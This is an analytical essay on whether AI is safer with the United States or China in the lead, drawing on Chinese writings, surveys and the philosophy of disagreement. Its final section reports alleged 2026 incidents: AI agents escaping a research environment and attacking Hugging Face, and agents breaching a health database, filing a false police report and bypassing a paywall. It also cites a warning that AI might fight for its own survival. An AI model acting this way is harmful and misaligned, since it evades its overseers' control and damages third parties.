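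A statement is evidence of belief only if believers are more likely to make it than nonbelievers. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain official believes American AI is a threat. Suppose 95% of believers in his position would say so in public, but 90% of nonbelievers would too, because their job requires it. Hearing him say it should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 51%. If 40% of believers but only 10% of nonbelievers would make a large sacrifice to counter the threat, seeing him do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. The same reasoning justifies giving extra weight to remarks meant for colleagues, views that depart from the official line, answers given in confidence, and actions that require sacrifice.

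### What military specialists write for one another

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines writing that few foreigners read. It covers all 140 articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. The articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Their writers were mainly officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. The researchers read each article and used software to count the words used.

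Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and the writers named it more often than all other countries combined. Their interest grew quickly from 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping American military superiority through new technology, and again when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top player at the board game Go. In 2017 Wang Li, of a state-owned electronics company, wrote that the United States was trying to widen its lead over potential opponents, and that "being backward means being under the control of others." Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the *PLA Daily* article on AGI, warned in 2016 that any country that fell behind in this field might never catch up, because war might leave it no time.

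These specialists feared the United States and also wanted to learn from it. They followed American strategy papers closely, borrowed American terms and measured China's progress against American programs. The study concludes that Beijing is as anxious about AI as Washington, but that Americans mostly worry about losing the race, while the Chinese writers wanted to narrow the gap.

The admiration is a good reason to think the fear was real. Nobody in Beijing requires an officer to praise American military innovation, and articles in Chinese technical journals have little use as diplomacy. But these writers feared being behind, and the study does not report any of them arguing that Chinese superiority would make the world safer.

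It also can't show how widely the Chinese military shared these views. People who publish on military AI tend to be enthusiasts, and an engineer who wants funding has reason to stress the American threat. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", were rare exceptions. A search by title misses relevant articles whose titles use other words, and openly published articles contain neither secrets nor the military's official position. The sample ends in 2022, when Chinese models were much further from the frontier, so the modest aim of catching up may have changed since.

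### Early warnings about extreme risks

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, compares public statements by senior scientists, company leaders and officials in both countries. Wasil and Durgin found the Chinese statements by searching for terms such as 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). Experts in both countries worried about AGI, about AI that escapes human control, and about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic."

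The main difference concerned speech. The Chinese security standards that contained warnings about deceptive and self-replicating models also called for companies to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin also noted that China had not announced an AI safety institute, but it has since founded one, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has studied.

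The comparison doesn't show how common such fears were, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they described their selection as subjective. The dates of some statements are more useful. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI might come to defend its own "right to survive" and fight human beings. That was six years before Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI, so Fang was not repeating a required phrase, whatever his motives were.

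### Scholars who describe a shared danger

Some Chinese scholars hardly discuss which country should lead. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, since 2019. In June 2026, CISS published five essays in English and Chinese, including Lu Chuanying's on the two paths to AGI. The English edition of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mostly treats the rivalry as a problem that the two countries share.

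Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, wants the two countries to stop seeing each other only as technological competitors and become "co-risk bearers." He would start from the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons, and bring in Britain, France and Russia. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. His colleague Dong Ting writes that when trust is low, each government assumes the worst about anything unclear, such as a video of unknown origin. She proposes an arrangement, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, that would give both sides a few hours to check before they respond.

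Qi Haotian of Peking University goes furthest in treating the two countries alike. He writes that each speeds up because it fears falling behind, so they could "win the race but lose security." He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. He thinks both countries hope to use AI to change the status quo in their own favor, not merely preserve it. This view is hard to reconcile with the official picture of China as a steadying power.

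Qi makes the same point in the Chinese edition, which also includes Sun's phrase about shared risk (风险共担者). The Chinese text doesn't play down the shared danger, as it probably would if the scholars had written about it only to please foreigners. Still, the message was convenient for Beijing, since Trump and Xi had just agreed to open official talks on AI. CISS also accepts research commissions from the foreign ministry and other ministries.

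Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, varies her emphasis from one piece to another. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, March 2026) describes suspicion on both sides. She wrote that Americans see Chinese AI as a challenge to their system, that Chinese see American talk of security as a cover for containment, and that each side judges any proposal by whether it helps the other. She added that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials tend to want trust before they cooperate. This is a fair description of a mutual problem, though she traces its origin to a change in American policy. In the June collection she likewise asks only Washington to change its mindset.

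By August she was closer to the official line. In *Beyond the AI race* (2026), written for China Daily after Xi's speech at WAIC, she described "two competing visions", one of AI as a strategic asset and the other, which she attributed to China, of AI as a global public good. She still called for cooperation, so the two essays don't contradict each other. Both were for foreign readers, so the difference probably reflects the outlet and the occasion more than the audience. Reading only one of them would give a poor idea of what she thinks.

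Xue Lan also emphasizes different things in different settings. In April 2026, four months before his *People's Daily* article, he and the Chinese AI safety researcher Zeng Yi joined two American experts by video for a discussion on Capitol Hill. According to China-US Focus, Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to talk about the dangers of runaway AI and possible cooperation.

### What surveys ask

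None of the surveys described here asked people in China whether the world would be safer with China ahead in AI, but five asked related questions. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students at the country's two most prestigious universities. The other four sampled adults more broadly: Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*; CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025); the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*; and Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

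| Survey | Sample in China | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students, online, April 2024 | Will AI develop safely without US-China cooperation? | 60.7% no, 25.7% yes |
| Smeltz and colleagues | 1,002 adults, by phone, April to June 2025 | What leadership role should China play in the world? | 48% shared, 41% dominant, 11% none |
| CISS | 2,000 adults, online, July and September 2025 | Which statements about American strategy toward China are right? | 78.8% chose containing China's rise |
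| Carter Center | 2,506 adults from a survey panel, October 2025 to January 2026 | Is the United States a threat to China's national security? | 73% yes, 14% no |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 2,036 adults, December 2025 | Should AI rules be national or international? | Preference for national rules |

Most respondents accept the danger claim's premise that the United States threatens China. They are less worried about AI itself. In the CISS survey, about 60% rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or very high threat to China, the highest share for any of 17 dangers. About 30% said the same of uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence. The public also sees room for cooperation. In the Carter Center's survey, 68% said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation.

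The hostility seems sincere but easy to influence. CISS gave some respondents news reports to read before they rated the United States out of 100. Those who read nothing gave it an average of 41. The average was 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. If a little reading can move opinion this much, years of reading media that the party supervises have probably shaped it too. A Chinese respondent may be honest in calling America a threat and still have had little chance to hear the opposite case.

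Support for Chinese dominance is more surprising. The questionnaire in NORC's *2025 Chicago Council Survey* (2025) let respondents choose whether China should be "the dominant leader", play "a shared leadership role" or play no leadership role. The 41% who chose dominance went well beyond anything Xi says to foreigners. College graduates, who presumably wrote nearly all the Chinese texts discussed so far, preferred shared leadership by 57% to 35%. However, the question was not about AI or safety, and people may want their country to dominate out of pride. In the same survey, 77% said China should be more willing to decide international problems within the United Nations, even if that sometimes meant accepting a policy that was not its first choice.

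Lundgren and Tallberg used a less direct method. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in their aim, in who would make the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. Varying these features together let them estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Chinese respondents preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, and national rules to international ones. They leaned toward safety over innovation, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The preference for national rules suggests that respondents were not just reciting the diplomatic message, since Chinese diplomats constantly promote governance through the United Nations.

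When asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students most often chose surveillance, which 27% ranked first. No official would have prompted that answer, and the students gave it even though, according to a longer account of the survey, they had to supply their WeChat accounts to be paid. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. But these were students at two elite universities, and they answered before DeepSeek's success changed how people in both countries saw the race.

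Fear still affects what people tell pollsters. According to The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025), the researchers behind the phone survey thought that self-censorship and worry about monitoring influenced some answers. In that survey, 83% called Russia a friend of China and 76% said the same of North Korea. Yawei Liu, one of the researchers, said this "counters common sense in China." Carter Center's *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey* treats the contradictions in the results as a sign that interviewers had reached real people. They probably had, but people who answer frankly on one subject can still be guarded on another.

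Pollsters have asked Americans more directly about leadership in AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a similar question with a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. Neither question was about whether an American lead would make the world safer.

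Surveys outside China show how far people there accept each country's claim to be a good steward of AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, not including China. According to IT-Online, Pew questioned 28,333 adults in 24 of them and ran two separate surveys in the United States. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China.

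China did much better in some of the countries it hopes to win over. More people trusted than distrusted it to regulate AI in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, though at least half the people in each country also trusted the United States. The answers to Pew's survey reflect people's general view of China at least as much as their knowledge of its AI policy. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavorable view.

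### What China has paid for

China's biggest sacrifices support the idea that its leaders fear dependence on the United States. The government is spending heavily on a domestic chip industry, and in early 2026 it was still passing up Nvidia chips that would have helped Chinese laboratories immediately. It would have little reason to make these sacrifices if it talked about AI hegemony only for effect.

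There is less evidence of this kind for the fear of losing control of AI. A government that took the danger very seriously might hold back a valuable model or admit foreign inspectors, and none of the official texts discussed so far commits China to either. China's record on less demanding commitments is mixed. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the safety pledges for companies. Those pledges are voluntary, and they are easy to keep until a company has to delay a product to do so.

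Spending cannot reveal whether anyone believes the lead claim, because China would need the same chips and laboratories for growth or defense alone.

### What silence can prove

Chinese scholars rarely, if ever, publish the view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger other countries, but their silence is almost no evidence that they reject it. If half of them privately held this view and only 2% of those dared to publish it, finding no trace of it in one scholar's work would lower the chance that he held it only from 50% to about 49.5%. The absence of criticism of Chinese military AI, or of the party's control over the technology, is weak evidence for the same reason. Authors know roughly where the limits are and avoid them, editors remove much of what remains, and outsiders can't tell how many articles people decided not to write.

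Official texts rarely claim that AI would be safer with China in the lead. This is slightly stronger evidence of what officials believe, because saying that China should be ahead is not forbidden. Di, for example, says openly that China should win. But an official who claimed that Chinese supremacy would be good for everyone would come close to endorsing the hegemony that China has promised never to seek, so he might well believe it without saying it.

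Unofficial dialogues offer some of the private conversation that is the obvious way around censorship. Xiao writes in the June collection that many of the Chinese and American experts she has met in these talks have similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. Her testimony deserves some weight because she has attended the meetings. But she helps run a center that organizes such talks, and the people who attend already think talking is worthwhile.

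## How the mirrored claim weakens the argument for a democratic lead

Chinese claims that AI is safer with China in the lead conflict with the claim that it is safer with democracies in the lead. An outside observer can't accept both, but the conflict doesn't show that both are false. One side may be right, and the other side's repeating its own claim wouldn't change that.

If China claimed that AI is safer with China in the lead, in the same terms the United States uses for itself, the American claim could still be true, so critics are mistaken to treat the symmetry as a refutation. But the symmetry may still weaken the American argument. It may show that the American claim is poor evidence, show that the rule behind it would send both countries racing, or leave Beijing with no reason to hold back. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others. They are easiest to explain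 if we assume that China's leaders sincerely believe the full claim that AI is safer with China in the lead, though their statements don't establish that they do.

### A claim that a country would make anyway

The evidential argument is short:

1. A government whose lead would make the world more dangerous would almost certainly still call itself the safer leader.
2. A statement that someone would make whether or not it was true is weak evidence for it.
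3. So an American assurance that the world is safer with America ahead should hardly raise anyone's confidence that it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such an assurance should change an observer's mind. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would be a safer leader than China. She also thinks the probability that Washington would claim to be safer is 98% if this is true and 95% if it is false. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the United States is the safer leader in 600 and makes the claim in 588 of them. It is not the safer leader in the other 400, but still makes the claim in 380. The claim is therefore true in 588 of the 968 cases in which it is made, so hearing it raises her estimate only from 60% to about 61%.

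Better evidence would raise her confidence much more. Suppose she learns something that has a 60% chance of being true if the United States is the safer leader and a 20% chance if it is not. She would find it in 360 of the 600 worlds and 80 of the 400, so her confidence should rise to about 82%.

The same calculation applies to the Chinese claim. If Beijing is just as prone to praise itself, there is a 95% chance that it will claim to be the safer leader when the United States is safer, and a 98% chance when China is. The two claims then cancel, and the observer returns to exactly 60%. She has no reason to go lower, so the Chinese claim on its own barely weakens the American case. People who had taken American confidence as strong evidence must revise their estimates more. An official who had reached 82% because his government seemed so sure of itself should drop to about 61% once he sees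 that it would have seemed sure either way.

Cold War psychologists tested something close to the first premise. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp reported that American university students applied a double standard, judging actions by the United States more kindly than similar or identical actions by the Soviet Union. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen about 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. They used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items people tend to rate alike. For both countries the largest group consisted of warlike or hostile actions, while the three smaller groups had little in common. So the students seem to have recognized hostile acts as a distinct category whichever country committed them, and the double standard may have come from how much they were willing to excuse.

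*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) describes a repeat of the experiment with American and French-Canadian students, using Oskamp's statements that still applied and some newer ones. Both groups had a double standard, though it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party made little difference. The Canadian result matters for an argument about the United States and its allies because it suggests that people make the same exception for an allied country as for their own. If so, an ally's confidence in American leadership is not a fully independent opinion.

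Later experiments changed only the name attached to a proposal. Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a drastic cut in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The plan seemed even-handed or good for the United States to 90% of respondents when they were told it came from President Reagan, 80% when told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this lower opinion of an adversary's proposal reactive devaluation (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*).

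Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, found the same habit on both sides of a conflict. Israeli Jews thought less of a plan their own government had written when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

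Some of this is reasonable. An opponent's support for a deal is a clue about whom the deal favors, and someone who knows little about warheads may do well to use it. A person could also have good reasons to trust one country with a missile more than another, so a double standard is not always a mistake. But people on opposite sides each favor their own, and their judgments can't all be right, so these studies make it plausible that people would favor their own side without good reason. The studies are about students, pedestrians and ordinary citizens, whereas the premise is about governments. But governments have every motive that citizens have, and they also have elections to win and allies to reassure, so a treasury secretary of any country would be very unlikely to announce that the world would be safer with the rival ahead.

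Better relations between the two countries might not make such claims more informative, because people can apparently praise their own country without much hostility toward the other. The Carnegie Endowment's study of American and Chinese opinion (2015) found that people who thought very highly of their own country did not necessarily think poorly of the other.

Advocates of a democratic lead have a good answer, which is that their argument relies on courts, elections and a free press rather than on America's opinion of itself. They can say it doesn't matter that patriotism would have led them to the same conclusion if they also have reasons for it. The philosopher White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which both explains and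 justifies his belief. To debunk a belief, a critic has to show that its cause has little to do with whether it is true, and that the believer has nothing else to support it.

Whether the answer works depends on who gives it. Bessent gave no reason for his claim, so the evidential argument leaves it with almost no force, but that argument does not weaken Aschenbrenner's appeal to the way democracies correct their mistakes. Anthropic gives little support for its premise about democratic governments, so much of the confidence of a reader who accepts it probably comes from what the reader already believed.

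The argument also applies less to a whole society than to its government. Americans are free to write that an American lead would be dangerous, and some do. If most independent experts heard these critics out and still favored an American lead, their agreement would be better evidence than any official's statement, because they could have concluded otherwise. Censorship makes agreement among Chinese scholars less informative.

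### What to make of a rival who is equally sure

An American official and a Chinese official may each study the evidence for themselves and conclude that their own country would be the safer leader. Philosophers disagree about how far a reasonable person should change her mind when she learns of such a disagreement, and in particular about whether she may use her own view of the question to discount her opponent's.

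In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes two friends who are equally good at judging horse races. One is confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now think the other is equally likely to be right. If one of them could reasonably stay 70% sure of himself each time they disagreed, then after many races he could conclude, without checking any results, that his friend had made most of the mistakes and that he was the better judge. That would be absurd, because he would only have compared her opinions with his own. Elga calls this bootstrapping. A government does the same if it treats each disagreement with its rival as further proof of the rival's bad judgment.

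In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen states a more general principle, which he calls Independence. When we decide how much weight to give someone's opinion on a question, we should not rely on the reasoning behind our own answer. An American therefore can't dismiss the Chinese official on the grounds that the United States is safer and anyone who denies it must be wrong. She can still point out that Chinese officials work under censorship, since that is a reason to doubt their stated opinions whichever country is safer.

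Christensen's examples show when someone should stay confident despite disagreement. Two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less sure. But suppose the first friend gets $43 after working the sum on paper, checking it, and repeating it on a reliable calculator, and the second still announces $45 after seeming to do the same. The first friend may stay fairly confident. Two people this careful almost never disagree, so something odd has happened, such as a joke, a lie or a lapse of attention. He can rule out most of these for himself but not for her. Christensen calls this knowledge about oneself "personal information", a term from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey.

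The sober driver has personal information of this kind: he remembers drinking water, which is much better evidence than feeling fit to drive. Elga discusses a man named Bob who expects to be drunk by midnight and confident that he can drive, so earlier in the evening he doubts that he will be fit to. If Bob is wise, he will hand over his keys while he still has those doubts. A government can similarly accept courts, inspectors or treaties that will bind it later, when it may feel sure of itself.

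A powerful state may be more like the man in another of Christensen's examples, who takes a pill in a drug trial that may or may not damage his ability to do algebra. He feels clear-headed either way. Afterward he watches recordings of earlier sessions and sees himself heatedly defending obvious errors, so he should be far less sure of his next answer than he feels. A country that looks back at wars it once felt certain about has similar evidence against its own confidence, and its officials can't remove the doubt by checking that they are sincere.

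Elga himself gives the best objection to treating Washington and Beijing like the friends at the racetrack. He describes Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be as reliable on the subject as she is, and she need not give Beth's view equal weight. American and Chinese officials likewise disagree about elections, one-party rule, free speech and Taiwan. Hardly any of them would consider the other side an equally good judge of which political system could be trusted with powerful AI.

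This means an American has little duty to move halfway toward the Chinese view. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese official who thinks Americans are wrong about sovereignty and the use of force, so both can stay confident even though at least one of them is wrong. The American can rely on this reasoning only as far as she has good grounds for her views on the related questions. If those views come from the same loyalty as her view of AI, they add no support for it.

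People often dismiss an opponent as biased instead of answering his argument. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often this can keep a belief rational in the face of disagreement. Americans can explain Chinese confidence by propaganda and national pride, but the charge of bias applies to them too. National pride is also common in the United States, and the double-standard experiments found the bias in Americans.

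Other philosophers reject the equal-weight view. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, holds that the quality of the original evidence still matters, so someone who judged it well may change their view less than someone who judged it badly. In one of his cases, the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim. One person correctly arrives at 20%, while an equally able colleague arrives at 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, which Kelly thinks gives the colleague's mistake as much weight as the first person's correct judgment.

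In his reply, Christensen distinguishes an outsider from the two people involved. An outsider can treat both opinions as checks on her own reading of the evidence, and since one confirms it, she should end up below 50%. The person who read the evidence correctly can't use her own opinion as a check on itself, so her colleague's dissent is the only outside opinion she has. She should move to 50%, even though the dissent is misleading in this case. If Christensen is right, a Kenyan official could reasonably give American confidence more weight than the Americans themselves could, as long as the official had reason to think they had judged carefully.

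The dispute is still open. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's principle and proposes a revised version. *More hope for conciliationism*, a later defense of giving ground, concedes that philosophers have not settled whether evidence of one's own fallibility should change one's other beliefs at all. An argument about AI policy should not depend on how they settle it. The evidential argument doesn't, because it requires only the recognition that Washington would have praised itself whether or not it deserved the praise. Nobody has to regard Chinese officials as equally good judges.

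### A rule that sends both countries racing

Suppose the American official keeps her confidence and acts on it. Her rule is roughly that a country should race to get ahead if it is confident that the world would be safer with it in front. The argument from a shared rule is that this cannot be a good rule for making the world safer:

1. Both governments are confident that they would be the safer leader.
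2. If both follow the rule, both race.
3. The world is less safe when both race than when neither does.
4. A rule for making the world safer is a bad one if following it makes the world less safe.

The philosopher Derek Parfit analyzed this kind of failure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his terms, a person successfully follows a theory by doing what actually best serves the aims it gives him. Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone following it successfully leaves those aims worse served than if nobody had followed it. He called a theory indirectly collectively self-defeating if the aims suffer because people try to achieve them.

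Whether the self-defeat is direct or indirect depends on what the two governments want. If Washington cares only about the safety of Americans and Beijing only about the safety of Chinese people, racing could be the better choice for each, whatever the other did, and still leave both populations in more danger, which would be direct self-defeat. But the lead claim is about the safety of the whole world, which gives both governments the same aim. Parfit argued that a theory that gives everyone the same aims can't be directly self-defeating, because people who together best achieve a common aim have followed the theory. If two governments that both want a safe world endanger it by racing, at least one of them must have misjudged something, such as which of them was safer or what a race would do. The fault is then in their confidence, and the self-defeat is indirect.

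An advocate of an American lead could object that this misstates the rule. A country should race if it *is* safer, not if it merely thinks so, and only one country can satisfy that condition. This rule is better on paper, but a government can act only on its own opinion of whether it is safer, so two confident governments would still both race.

His more serious objection is that American officials decide only what the United States does. If China is going to race regardless, American restraint will lead to China winning rather than to nobody racing. Suppose the car is already rolling downhill and the drunk man is reaching for the wheel. The rule "take the wheel if you are sure that you are sober" would work badly for people in general, but that is no reason for the sober man to let go. Parfit gives this objection some support, since he thought that collective self-defeat counts against a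 moral code, which is meant for everyone, but does not refute a theory of what it is rational for one person to do.

The shared-rule argument shows that confidence in American judgment is not enough to justify racing, though it does not show that the United States should slow down. The advocate also has to show that China would race whatever the United States did. That is hard to show, since Chan found none of his signs of a Chinese sprint toward AGI in early 2026. If Beijing is not yet sprinting, American racing might persuade it to start.

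The third premise also depends on what racing involves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the most reckless form, in which governments drop safety rules to move faster. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that each country that does this exposes every country to cyberattacks, bioweapons that are easier to make and, eventually, systems that nobody can control. He also doubts that dropping the rules would gain a country much, since the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

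Abiri goes further than the shared-rule argument requires. He argues that giving up safeguards for speed is a bad national security strategy even if no other country does the same. If he is right, advocates of a democratic lead should reject this form of racing whatever they think of China. His figure for the closing gap is less decisive, because it measures only one period, and Anthropic's later paper still put American systems several months ahead and proposed ways to widen the lead. Even a short lead would also matter to a government that believed a few months could decide a war.

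Anthropic mainly wants to slow China down by denying it chips and computing power, which doesn't require weaker safety rules at home. The shared-rule argument has less force against this approach, but it still applies. If a country's confidence that it is the safer side justifies holding back a rival, it also justifies Chinese limits on the rare earths that American industry needs, and Chinese efforts to get around the chip controls. Washington condemns both, perhaps rightly, but it needs a reason other than being the safer side, because Beijing could make the same claim.

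### A reason that only one side can accept

In the democratic-lead argument, a wide lead should bring the rival into safety agreements, so at some point the plan depends on Beijing choosing to hold back. According to the persuasion argument, Beijing can act only on reasons it accepts, and it can't accept "let us lead, because we are safer" while it believes the reverse. It would first have to give up its own claim, and the American statement gives it no reason to. The American claim could therefore be entirely true and still fail to persuade Beijing.

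Claims of superiority may even make restraint harder. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment conducted during the US-China trade war. It found that certain ways of presenting events as a win reduced the public backlash the Chinese government faced for backing down. When the United States used the same language, it could undermine Beijing's effort to calm the dispute, even if the United States was the one backing down. The experiment concerned trade, and a one-party state can ignore public opinion more easily than an elected government can. Still, a Chinese leader who wanted to accept limits on AI could do so more easily if Americans were not calling those limits a victory.

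The source of a proposal can also turn some audiences against it and not others. Maoz and colleagues found that when a plan came from Israel's dovish government, Arab respondents and Jewish hawks both saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. In a third study, the researchers looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who offered them. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington might take "safety inspection" to mean espionage, and an American hawk might take "equal participation" to mean theft.

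Americans could try to find better reasons by imagining Beijing's perspective. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American competition with China, Abbe (2026) considers this necessary but warns that it can amplify a conflict instead of resolving it. American observers tend toward egocentric bias, reading their own outlook into others, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. So an American trying to work out what would convince Beijing may settle on reasons that would convince an American.

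Aschenbrenner would probably reply that Beijing could accept the winner's terms out of self-interest, so nobody needs to convince it of American virtue. States do make such bargains, and export controls, to the extent that they work, do not require China's consent.

But China would trust the promises of a victorious United States only if it believed the United States was safe with overwhelming power, and it rejects that belief. So the argument needs that claim after all. The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give up its weapons once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept an arrangement that left the Americans armed in the meantime, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any offer, so this case doesn't prove that bargaining from a commanding lead must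 fail.

Rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other if both have reason to want it and both can check compliance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile forces while each still saw the other as the threat. Both wanted to avoid a ruinous war and endless spending on weapons, and each could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite. An American who wants Chinese restraint would do better to speak of dangers that both governments acknowledge, such as losing control of an AI system, and to propose limits that also bind the United States. This approach is harder to combine with a permanent American lead, though not impossible, because the leading country could accept inspections that barely hinder it and still stay ahead.

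The persuasion argument undermines the expectation that a lead will produce safety cooperation more or less by itself. It doesn't settle whether the United States should try to lead. An advocate who gave up that expectation could still defend a lead as a deterrent, but this would be a case for surviving a dangerous rivalry without ending it.

### If China does not mean it, or does not go that far

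Chinese leaders mostly stop short of claiming that AI is safer with China in the lead, and outsiders can't be sure how much of what they do say is sincere. This matters very little to the evidential argument, which depends on what Americans would say if the United States were not the safer leader. The argument would hold even if China had never mentioned AI. An insincere Chinese claim would illustrate it especially well, because a government would be calling itself safe without believing it.

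The rarity of explicit Chinese lead claims counts slightly against the first premise, because it suggests that not every great power says the world needs it in the lead. If the observer therefore lowers her estimate of how likely Washington would be to make the claim if it were false, from 95% to 80%, hearing the claim would still raise her confidence only from 60% to about 65%.

Sincerity matters far more to the philosophers' question about disagreement. If a Chinese official privately thinks the United States would be the safer leader, or has no view, his public statement gives an American no second opinion to weigh. Christensen makes the same allowance for a friend who may be joking or lying about her share of the bill. If the official sincerely believes only the danger claim, he and the American still disagree about whether the United States would use great power responsibly, but they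 may both think a dominant China would be dangerous too.

The shared-rule argument fails in its original form if Beijing does not believe that it would be the safer leader, because the rule would then not permit it to race. But the same problem arises under a closely related rule, that a country should race if it is confident that its rival's dominance would be dangerous. Washington meets this condition, and China's expensive effort to stop depending on American chips suggests that Beijing does too. This version is somewhat milder, because a government that wants only to prevent American dominance can stop once it has caught up, without having to take the lead. Washington may not notice the difference, though, since it would lose its wide lead either way.

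The persuasion argument depends least on what China claims about itself. Beijing can refuse to rely on American goodwill without claiming anything about its own leadership, and an official who privately admired American safety work would still have trouble accepting American supremacy in public. If Chinese leaders mean only the no-monopoly claim, an agreement should be easier to reach, because they could accept limits that bound both countries equally. But they would have to refuse any terms that left the United States in command, however responsible it was.

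## Whether the two claims are equally well supported

Two governments can make the same claim about themselves, and the evidence may still support only one of them. An advocate of a democratic lead can therefore answer the symmetry arguments by pointing to evidence that doesn't depend on either government's opinion of itself.

The evidence is mixed, partly because "safer" covers at least four questions: whether a country prevents accidents, including the loss of control over an AI system; whether it keeps criminals from misusing its models; whether its government uses AI to repress its own people; and whether its government uses AI to coerce other countries. A country may do well on some of these and badly on others. On all four questions, the most useful evidence comes from outside testers, courts and reporters, and from admissions that hurt the people who make them.

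### Accidents and loss of control

The most serious known AI accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

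Earlier that month, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. No court has yet tested the allegations in either suit.

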